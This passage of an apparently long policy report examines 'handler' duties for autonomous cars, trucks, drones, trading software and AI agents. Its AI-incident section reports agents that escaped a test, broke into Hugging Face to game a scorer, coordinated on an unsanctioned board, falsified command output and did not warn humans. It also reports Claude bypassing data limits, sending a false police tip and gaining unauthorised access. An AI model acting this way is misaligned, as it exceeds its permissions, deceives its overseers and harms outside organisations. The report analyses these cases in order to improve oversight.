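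Even if the law did delay the British car, the walker may not have been the reason. A 4 mph limit would have made cars nearly useless even without anyone walking in front, and the 1896 Act removed both rules at once. There don't seem to be accident figures showing how many people or horses the walkers protected.

### Safety drivers and the Tempe crash

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car during tests and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Having a safety driver lets a company test on public roads before it can show that the car is safe without one. But the driver has to stay alert while almost nothing happens, which people do badly.

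In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television programme. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software repeatedly changed its classification of her and could not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, and a few months earlier had cut the crew from two people to one.

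The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's failure to supervise its drivers, and Arizona's weak oversight. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

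The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez could have braked. But Uber chose the software, the crew size and how it monitored its drivers, and a different choice on any of these could have prevented the death. A law that relied on the driver's fear of prosecution would have added nothing, since drivers could already go to prison for killing someone through negligence.

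The crash did hurt Uber. The company stopped testing on public roads for about nine months, and in 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival. The unit was also losing a lot of money, so the crash was not the only reason for the sale.

A single death can't show how often safety drivers fail or how many crashes they prevent. A company can estimate the number of crashes prevented by replaying each takeover in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. The estimate is only as accurate as the simulator's predictions of how other people on the road would have reacted.

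### Remote staff replace the driver

Once a company trusts the car without a driver, it moves the human to an office. A remote driver steers the car over a data link. A remote assistant answers questions or suggests a route, for example when a parked lorry blocks the lane, but the car still drives itself.

Remote assistants do a different job from safety drivers. They can free a stuck car, talk to passengers and deal with the police, but they can rarely prevent a crash that develops in a second or two, particularly if they look after many cars. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. This took seconds, and no remote assistant stopped it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding the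 cars unsafe and accusing the company of withholding information about the crash.

Moving to remote staff makes economic sense only if one person can handle many cars. Suppose 4,000 robotaxis each run 16 hours a day (the hours and the staffing ratio used here are invented). A safety driver in every car would require 64,000 hours of paid work a day, while one remote assistant for every 40 cars would require 1,600. The saving can be much smaller in a young business. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for every car, some of whom stepped in every few miles.

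### How California, Germany and Britain assign the duty

Under California's April 2026 rules, a company must test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A car must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase. The company must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

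Human duties continue after the safety driver leaves. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. When a car breaks a traffic law, the police can send a notice to the manufacturer. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the first draft of the rules would have required a special permit for all remote staff. The final version requires one only for remote drivers, while remote assistants need an ordinary driving licence. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate rules did not change.

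Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each car that drives without a human at the wheel to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If a fallen branch blocks the road, for example, the car might propose crossing a solid line and wait for permission. The supervisor approves only unusual decisions and doesn't have to watch the car all the time. The car must be able to stop safely by itself if the connection fails. The car's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure someone carries out the supervisor's duties.

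Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", legally responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Some cars will still need a person on board, the "user-in-charge", who must take over when the car signals. That person is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself, but stays responsible for things like insurance. Cars that don't need a user-in-charge must have a licensed operator, which oversees them and deals with breakdowns. The Act also provides for an individual within the company to be responsible for the safety information it gives the government. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so there are no results yet.

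| | Human role while the car drives itself | Who mainly answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety driver in early tests, remote staff later | The manufacturer |
| Germany | Technical supervisor, who approves unusual manoeuvres and can switch the car off | The keeper, who must arrange the supervision |
| Britain | Either a user-in-charge on board or a licensed operator's staff | The authorised company |

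Germany passed a national law on driverless vehicles before most countries did, but it has no driverless fleet on the scale of the largest American one. The law's requirement for a human supervisor is unlikely to be the reason, because American companies employ people to do similar work anyway. The leading robotaxi companies are American and Chinese and mostly started in their home countries, so a clear law may matter less than having a company ready to use it.

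### Robotaxi numbers and crashes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It hoped to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Many people will therefore pay for a ride with no human driver, even if they might say otherwise in a survey. The availability of remote staff may make them feel safer, but the ride figures don't measure that.

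Waymo publishes its crash record and compares it with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

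Over the whole distance, this works out to about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The difference is much too large to be luck. The comparison also includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires, so outsiders can check much of it. Estimating the human crash rates takes more judgment. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for an estimated 32% that go unreported. It also adjusts for its cars driving more in busier parts of town. It doesn't adjust the other two rows for unreported crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look better than they are. These choices could change the size of the gap but are unlikely to close it.

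More importantly for the argument about handlers, the table compares a computer with ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show whether a safety driver still improves safety. Testing that would require comparing Waymo's cars with and without one, on the same streets and with the same software. A safety driver might prevent some of the remaining crashes, or cause new ones by grabbing the wheel unnecessarily. If safety drivers had prevented all three serious crashes, Waymo would have had to pay them for 271 million miles of driving. At 15 mph and $30 an hour, both figures invented for illustration, that would be about $540 million, or $180 million per crash prevented.

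The figures are also evidence against the claim that strict rules keep companies away. About 55% of Waymo's driverless miles were in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, although California demanded more of companies than Arizona or Texas did. But Waymo is a Californian company with wealthy owners and good customers nearby. A smaller company might have gone elsewhere or given up.

### Driverless trucks

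California's legislature passed two bills to require a trained human on board any self-driving truck of more than 10,000 pounds, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, supported the bills, saying they would protect road safety and jobs. Newsom replied that state regulators already had the powers they needed to make the trucks safe.

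Driverless trucks remained illegal in California after the vetoes because a separate state rule still banned all self-driving vehicles of that weight. Carrier Atlas reports that many Californian companies tested their largest trucks in states such as Texas because they had no legal way to do so at home. The ban evidently moved testing to other states, so a study of California alone would have overstated the damage to innovation. Nor can that damage be blamed on a handler requirement, since California did not allow these trucks even with a safety driver.

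The April 2026 rules lifted the ban and required trucks to go through the same stages as cars, but with ten times the mileage. Companies must complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, according to Trucking Dive. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and its rival Kodiak received the first permits in August. By September a Kodiak truck was carrying produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026).

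A temporary duty of this kind costs far less than the permanent one in the vetoed bills. Suppose a driver costs $50 an hour and the truck averages 50 mph, so the driver adds $1 a mile. Drivers for the first 500,000 miles would cost $500,000, and 20 trucks that each cover 500 miles a day could finish those miles in 50 days. Under a permanent duty, a company with 1,000 trucks that each drive 100,000 miles a year would pay $100 million every year. The company would have little reason to buy the technology unless it prevented a lot of crashes or let the human rest while the truck drove.

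Kodiak said the new rules provided regulatory clarity, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. That fits the theory that firms will accept a known duty in return for a clear route to market, though Kodiak had an obvious reason to welcome rules that opened one of the country's largest freight markets. The Teamsters have asked a court to strike down the rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). The union accuses the California DMV of skipping a required study of the economic effects and neglecting other road users' safety, according to 铅笔如有神助's *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

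Texas law didn't require a human in the truck when Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer in that seat because the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, was concerned about prototype parts in the truck and asked for one. The observer was not there to drive. Aurora insisted that its system didn't need one but agreed in order to preserve the partnership.

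So a company may have to keep a human on board even where no law requires one, because a supplier, insurer or customer insists. Like DuPont in the implant crisis, Paccar had few sales to set against the risk of lawsuits. A private demand is easier to change than a law, and Paccar knew its own parts better than a legislator would. But a manufacturer might demand an observer to protect itself from blame, even if the observer makes no one safer.

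Other companies are still trying to remove the human operator. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that Kodiak expected to start driverless long-haul deliveries by the end of 2026 and described its safety case as 93% complete. That figure measures progress through the company's own list of evidence, so the remaining 7% could contain the hardest items.

### Drones and the pilot on the ground

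The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required a human pilot for small commercial drones since 2016 under rules known as Part 107. The pilot must pass a knowledge test and hold a certificate. They have final authority over the flight, are directly responsible for it, and can fly only one drone at a time. The pilot or an observer working with them must keep the drone within sight.

Pilots of crewed aircraft avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window. A small drone has nobody on board to look, and its equipment often can't do the job, so its pilot has to keep watch. In January 2025, a man lost sight of his drone over the Los Angeles wildfires, and it punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane. The crew landed safely. The collision shows why the FAA wants someone to watch, but the flight broke the rules, so it also shows that a rule can't make them do it.

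A company that wants to fly farther can apply for a waiver by showing how it will keep the flight safe without a pilot watching, for example with radar, cameras, or observers along the route. Waivers let the FAA learn from limited operations before it writes a general rule, but each applicant has to make its own case and wait for an answer. Drone delivery companies have also had to get certificates and exemptions under airline rules written for much larger aircraft.

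Requiring one pilot per drone makes delivery expensive. As a made-up example, if a flight takes 15 minutes and a pilot costs $40 an hour, each delivery carries $10 in wages, which is a lot to add to the price of a takeaway meal. If one person oversaw 20 drones, this would fall to 50 cents. The requirement therefore restricts cheap, frequent flights most, while a company that inspects a bridge once a year would hardly notice the cost.

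The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight and move most of the responsibility from the pilot to the organisation. The organisation would name an operations supervisor, who answers for the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The drones would mostly fly themselves, but the coordinators could step in. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to help emergency services, inspection companies and delivery firms if the FAA gets the safety arrangements right.

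Removing the pilot who watches a drone shifts some of that work to other people. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to these drones in some circumstances, with exceptions that include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport. A pilot in an old plane without the equipment might not see a small drone in time to give way, so in practice many would need to buy a transmitter. The drone company's saving would then be larger than the overall saving. Pilots' objections are one reason *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes a clash between the rule's promise and fears about safety.

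The FAA proposed the rule on 7 August 2025, almost a year after Congress's deadline of September 2024. In January 2026 it reopened the public consultation on the equipment and right-of-way questions. Congress's auditors later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions. On 3 December 2026, Ryan reported that the White House's regulatory review office had had the final version since 10 July, and that the legal deadline was 7 December. Until the FAA issues the final rule, companies need either a pilot who keeps the drone in sight or special permission to do without one.

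The old pilot duty was only part of the reason for the long wait. The FAA also had to decide how to certify the drones, how they should avoid one another and who gives way. But the duty stayed in force while the agency worked on these questions, so companies whose drones could already fly safely beyond sight had to keep applying for permission one by one.

### Whether an early human made approval easier

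California comes closest to relaxing a human-operator requirement as evidence accumulates, because it ties each step to test miles and a safety case. The miles alone are weak evidence that a car is safe. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a driver has an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one, and a car three times as dangerous still has a 57% chance. That distance is long enough to expose frequent faults and train staff, but the regulator has to rely on the safety case, near misses and simulations for evidence about rarer ones.

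In other cases, other pressures mattered more. Carmakers and enthusiasts lobbied for the British change of 1896 before the country had enough cars to produce a safety record. Congress set the timetable for the drone rule, although the waivers gave the FAA some experience to draw on. While Californian truck companies were collecting their evidence in Texas, California's two truck bills failed because a governor disagreed with the legislature about who should decide.

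A safety driver probably made the first permits easier to get, because a regulator could allow a test without accepting that the car was safe on its own. But companies also used safety drivers in states that didn't require them, partly because they needed someone to drive the car back when its software couldn't handle a situation. The size of any advantage is unknown, because no state can be compared with an otherwise identical one that gave approval without a human. The advantage can also disappear quickly. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing after the Tempe crash, even though the car had a safety driver.

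Whether the duty has a defined end seems to matter more than whether a human is present at the start. The safety driver's role had one, so companies could plan for it and invest in reaching it. Parliament set no end for the walker's role and removed it for light vehicles only after 31 years. A handler law for AI agents could set an end point by requiring a human to approve an agent's first 50,000 actions and then only supervise it, if it had made few enough errors. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would finish this trial in five days, and if it made one mistake in every thousand actions, the approver would have about 50 to find. A disaster that happens once in 10 million actions would almost certainly not appear in the trial, and a new version of the model could make the old record a poor guide.

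## Incidents with trading software and AI agents, and how businesses responded

A system with a good safety record can still have faults in code that nobody has run recently. On 1 August 2012, such a fault cost the stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight then handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US market regulator, the SEC, describes how the router failed. In the days before the failure, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on. The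 old function no longer detected when an order had been filled, because Knight had moved its counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

Senior staff at Knight saw positions building up in one account when the market opened, but their monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. They couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which triggered the old function on those servers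 too.

Staff had also missed a warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who had understood them would have had almost an hour and a half to act.

The SEC had introduced its market access rule in November 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges. Their systems must block orders that look mistaken, such as duplicates, and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

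Knight therefore already had the equivalent of an answerable person for AI. Its chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012. Because of a drafting error that the chief executive didn't notice, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Correct wording would hardly have helped, because the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements sincerely believed that the controls complied. The reviews behind those statements had never covered the possibility of a router malfunction.

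Knight also had a financial reason to be careful. The $12 million penalty it paid in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule was less than 3% of what it had already lost.

Having a second technician check the installation would probably have helped more than making the chief executive more afraid of the consequences. The SEC found that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. A human approver could do that check because it involved only one software change, whereas approving the trades would have meant judging about 1,500 of them a second.

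Once trading had begun, a person could have reduced the loss but not prevented it. Assuming the loss built up evenly, Knight would still have lost about $50 million if a supervisor had disconnected the router after five minutes. An automatic limit could have reduced the loss much more. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have tripped almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of the strategies used by one trading group.

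### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when the agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI didn't notice, even though the agents did their damage over several days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

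Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI learned of it about a week after it happened. The company's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

But OpenAI staff could have stopped the test earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Another team had seen an agent using the board about a month earlier.

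OpenAI had supervisors, a working alarm and two weeks to act, so a law that merely required a supervisor would have added nothing. Making the supervisor personally answerable might have changed the decision, since stopping a test has an obvious downside and in June nobody could be sure that continuing would do harm. But it might also have led staff to stop many harmless tests. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded earlier, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the only account of this part comes from OpenAI.

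By mid-July a person would have struggled to follow events. Forlini reports that the agents exchanged 70,000 messages. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take about 194 hours, or 24 eight-hour shifts. The records also weren't fully reliable, because agents had deliberately falsified the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts that the investigators studied, although Greenblatt describes these as tests that were easy to notice. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, reports that METR found no evidence of any agent trying to warn a human, so supervisors can't count on agents to report one another.

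Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible or who was running it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 21 July, OpenAI identified the model and said it had been running it, as the security company Elcomsoft recounts. A register of handlers would have been little use on 17 July, because an agent that breaks into a computer has no reason to present its credentials, and OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were its own.

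### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company hadn't intended. Claude submitted sensitive forms, for example, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact "minimal".

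In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

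Anthropic told the police about the false homicide tip on 7 October, 81 days after its AI sent it. According to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), the company took more than two months to discover the tip. If it had got through, detectives could have spent that time on a false lead.

An approver could have stopped the tip by checking each form before Claude sent it. That might be practical if the agent sent few forms, but a test on randomly chosen pages could produce thousands. A simpler precaution would have been to let the agent fill in forms but block it from sending them. Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This prevents similar accidents during those evaluations but makes the evaluations less like the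 conditions in which customers use the model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, because an earlier search had missed some of the records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as severe.

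Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would have taken a person 153,000 hours, or almost 80 years of full-time work. No realistic number of handlers could do this without software. But Catalini and colleagues' warning about AI checking AI applies here, since Claude may overlook the same things when it reviews its own transcripts as it did the first time.

Anthropic has since changed its process so that software acts before people do. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a human. If the program recognises the attempt, the human can take an hour to work out what happened without the agent doing more damage.

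### An agent nobody could trace

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a code change to Matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh personally. Nobody could tell who was running the agent, and Shambaugh learned something about the owner only after the owner got in touch.

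Here, unlike at Knight, a person had time to act. The owner could have taken the post down and switched off the agent as soon as they knew about the post. Shambaugh could do neither, and had nobody to complain to. Registration would have helped if it had let Shambaugh, or the website that hosted the code, reach the owner on the same day. But an owner who wanted to stay anonymous would have registered only if the website had required it for agents.

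### Matching the remedy to the failure

In some of these incidents, victims couldn't identify the system's owner. In others, staff missed or misjudged a warning, or the system acted faster than anyone could respond. Each of these three failures needs a different remedy.

| Incident | Could a person have stopped it in time? | Main failure | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, before the market opened | Yes, with almost 90 minutes' warning | Attention | Someone assigned to read warnings and double-check installations |
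| Knight, after the market opened | Only after heavy losses | Speed | Automatic limit on positions |
| OpenAI's agents | Yes, in the two weeks after the June alert | Attention | Staff with instructions to stop a test until they can explain an alert |
| False police tip | Only by checking each form | Speed, then attention | Automatic block on sending forms, and regular checks of the records |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Yes, but only the owner | Identification | Registration that websites enforce |

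Knight already knew whose orders they were, so registration would not have helped it. More staff would have done little for Shambaugh unless the agent's owner had been one of them. A handler law that required only a name would therefore have addressed just one of the five cases in the table, and only if websites enforced it.

In the other cases, a law could still make a person answerable for setting the automatic limit and showing that it works. A bad limit can be expensive whether it is too loose or too strict. If Knight had stopped trading whenever a position reached $2 million, it might have interrupted legitimate business several times a day. A useful test at Knight would have been to send the router a flood of duplicate orders in a safe environment and see whether it stopped, but the firm could sign a statement that it had controls without running such a test.

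### Shared failures and invisible successes

Knight bore most of its loss, but its orders also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors trading those stocks got better or worse prices than they should have.

The OpenAI agents spread harm between organisations more directly. Axios reports that, besides Hugging Face, they got into the systems of a customer of the computing company Modal Labs, an account at another service, and later OpenAI's own systems. One decision at OpenAI in June could have protected all the victims, much as in the earlier example of firms that share a supplier, while a supervisor at any one victim could have protected only that organisation.

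Anthropic's four break-ins also had a common source, an outside partner that had built all four tests. In each test, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. If several AI developers had bought tests with the same mistake, each could have had a similar incident, however good its supervisors were.

All of these agents were being tested, though, and the ones behind the break-ins were running without the safeguards companies put on their public products. The incidents show that failures can spread between organisations, but not how often agents in ordinary use will cause this.

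Incident reports also can't show how often supervisors fail, because a dangerous action that a supervisor stops rarely becomes an incident. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 agents start to do something dangerous. If supervisors stop 950 of them, the public hears about the other 50. If supervisors stop only 100, the public hears about 900. In both cases a supervisor failed in every incident the public hears about, so someone who read only the incident reports would conclude that supervisors always fail.

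Researchers would need records of near misses, including those that automatic controls stopped, to estimate the real success rate. A handler law could require firms to keep these records. Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly a company looks for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it went back to its records, and a company that never searched would have reported fewer break-ins.

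### How banks, insurers and employers reacted

AI developers responded to the summer's incidents mostly by restricting their systems. Anthropic cut off web access. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some work on its models and delayed releasing one, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

In November 2026, UK banks were blocking AI agents from customers' accounts. A plausible reason is that it was unclear who was responsible for an agent's mistakes. A British bank normally has to refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. If a customer gives an agent access to an account and the agent pays the wrong person £2,000, the bank can argue that the customer authorised the agent, and the customer can reply that nobody authorised that payment. Both can also blame the developer.

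Supporters of handler laws can fairly cite banks' blocking of AI agents as a case in which doubt about who pays holds back adoption. But naming a handler would not remove that doubt, because the bank already knows who its customer is and still needs a rule on who bears the loss. Banks may also block agents because they can't tell them from criminals with stolen passwords, or because they want customers to use the bank's own app. If regulators settled only the refund question and banks then let agents in, that would be much stronger evidence that clear liability speeds up adoption.

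Some insurers have tried to avoid the risk, while others charge to cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover by using optional clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, tests a customer's AI system and offers cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses if the system later performs worse than expected.

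An insurance exclusion can slow adoption because a cautious firm won't take the uninsured risk, though a less cautious firm, or one with few assets, may take it. Armilla's approach supports adoption without requiring a handler, because its cover depends mainly on how well the system performs. An insurer might charge less if a competent person supervised the system, but only if it had evidence that supervision reduced claims. If insurers began to offer such discounts, their claims records could become some of the best data on the value of handlers.

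Some employers have started naming an owner for each agent without any law requiring it, much as Wiles and colleagues recommend. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a service for managing the accounts that agents use, lets a company record a human "sponsor" who is accountable for an agent. An owner who spends an hour a month on one agent costs only €384 a year at the €32 hourly wage that Renda and colleagues assumed. At that rate, a firm with 5,000 agents would need the equivalent of about 31 full-time employees. It could instead list one manager as the owner of all 5,000 at almost no cost, but that manager would have only about two minutes a month for each agent.

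Firms that name owners for their AI agents may well use more agents than firms that don't, but this wouldn't prove that naming owners made them more willing to adopt AI. Having many agents could instead be the reason they name owners, since a company with 5,000 agents needs a list to keep track of who set them up. To test the two explanations, a large employer could require owners in randomly chosen departments, then compare those departments with the rest a year later on how many agents they used and how many errors the agents made.

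The voluntary practice also weakens the case for forcing large companies to do the same, since many have their own reasons to keep track of their agents. But it doesn't cover people like the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, who had no employer to require a named handler.

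## Surveys of the public and of businesses

Large majorities say in polls that they want AI regulated and humans in charge of it. Supporters of handler laws cite these results as a sign that the laws would help adoption. But respondents give up nothing by answering a poll, and many of the questions are about regulation in general, which could mean anything from privacy rules to safety tests.

### Support for regulation and support for a responsible human

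*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, is one of the largest studies. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Seventy percent agreed that AI needs regulation, but the question did not mention a human responsible for the AI.

In a more relevant question, participants read a list of safeguards and indicated whether each would make them "more willing to trust" an AI system. At least "somewhat" agreeing were 84% for a human's ability to correct or override the system, 82% for clarity about who is accountable, 84% for staff training, and 86% for a right to keep their data out of the system. Because participants approved of almost every safeguard, their answers don't show which one they would give up first. A company could also make accountability clear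 by accepting responsibility itself, without naming an employee.

In the same study, 83% of people knew of no law or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was highest in China, at only 49%. A handler law can hardly reassure people who don't know about it, so any gain in trust would probably depend on firms telling customers about their handlers.

British survey results depend heavily on how a question is asked. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. When respondents could choose several things that would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier, and 65% chose a way to appeal against AI decisions. On a separate question about explaining decisions, only 37% said humans should always make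 the decisions.

When a survey asked people to weigh accuracy against an explanation, only 8% thought accuracy was more important. Yet in Horvath and colleagues' experiment, accuracy mattered much more to people than information about how the system worked. People seem to rank explanations above accuracy when asked about principles, but not when they choose between two systems. Appeals mattered to people in both studies.

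Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, provides the clearest evidence that people want a human to approve AI decisions. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. However, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in these decisions, so a human approver would not satisfy them. The share who would let AI assist without making the final decision was 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

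### Questions that name a price

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of US adults surveyed by Gallup wanted the government to maintain safety and security rules even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup did not ask them which rules they meant.

Four in five people in the EU's Special Eurobarometer survey agreed that AI should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers faced "some constraints", according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026). HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) dates the survey to February and March 2026.

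| Survey | What people would accept for the sake of regulation | For regulation | For speed or few rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US (Vigers and Lall) | Slower development of AI | 80% | 9% |
| Eurobarometer, EU (The Brussels Times) | Some constraints on developers | 80% | 15% |
| National AI Opinion Monitor, US (Rutgers) | Giving up "minimal regulation to promote innovation" | 59% | 25% |

Support was lowest in the survey that offered "strict" regulation. Respondents can easily favour "careful" regulation or "maintaining" rules because neither phrase commits them to new restrictions. The samples also differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

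Other polls ask whether voters would support AI regulation even if it meant losing the lead over China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered US voters still preferred stricter rules in April 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, also gave 1,007 likely voters the arguments against regulation. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but that question did not offer lighter regulation as an option.

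In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. People who already want AI to slow down may not see slower progress as a drawback of regulation. A handler would have other drawbacks for them, such as a higher fee or a longer wait for a loan decision. None of these survey questions mentions such drawbacks, which could greatly affect the answers. In the experiment on AI "employees", far fewer managers wanted an extra review once it carried a cost.

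### What stops businesses from using AI

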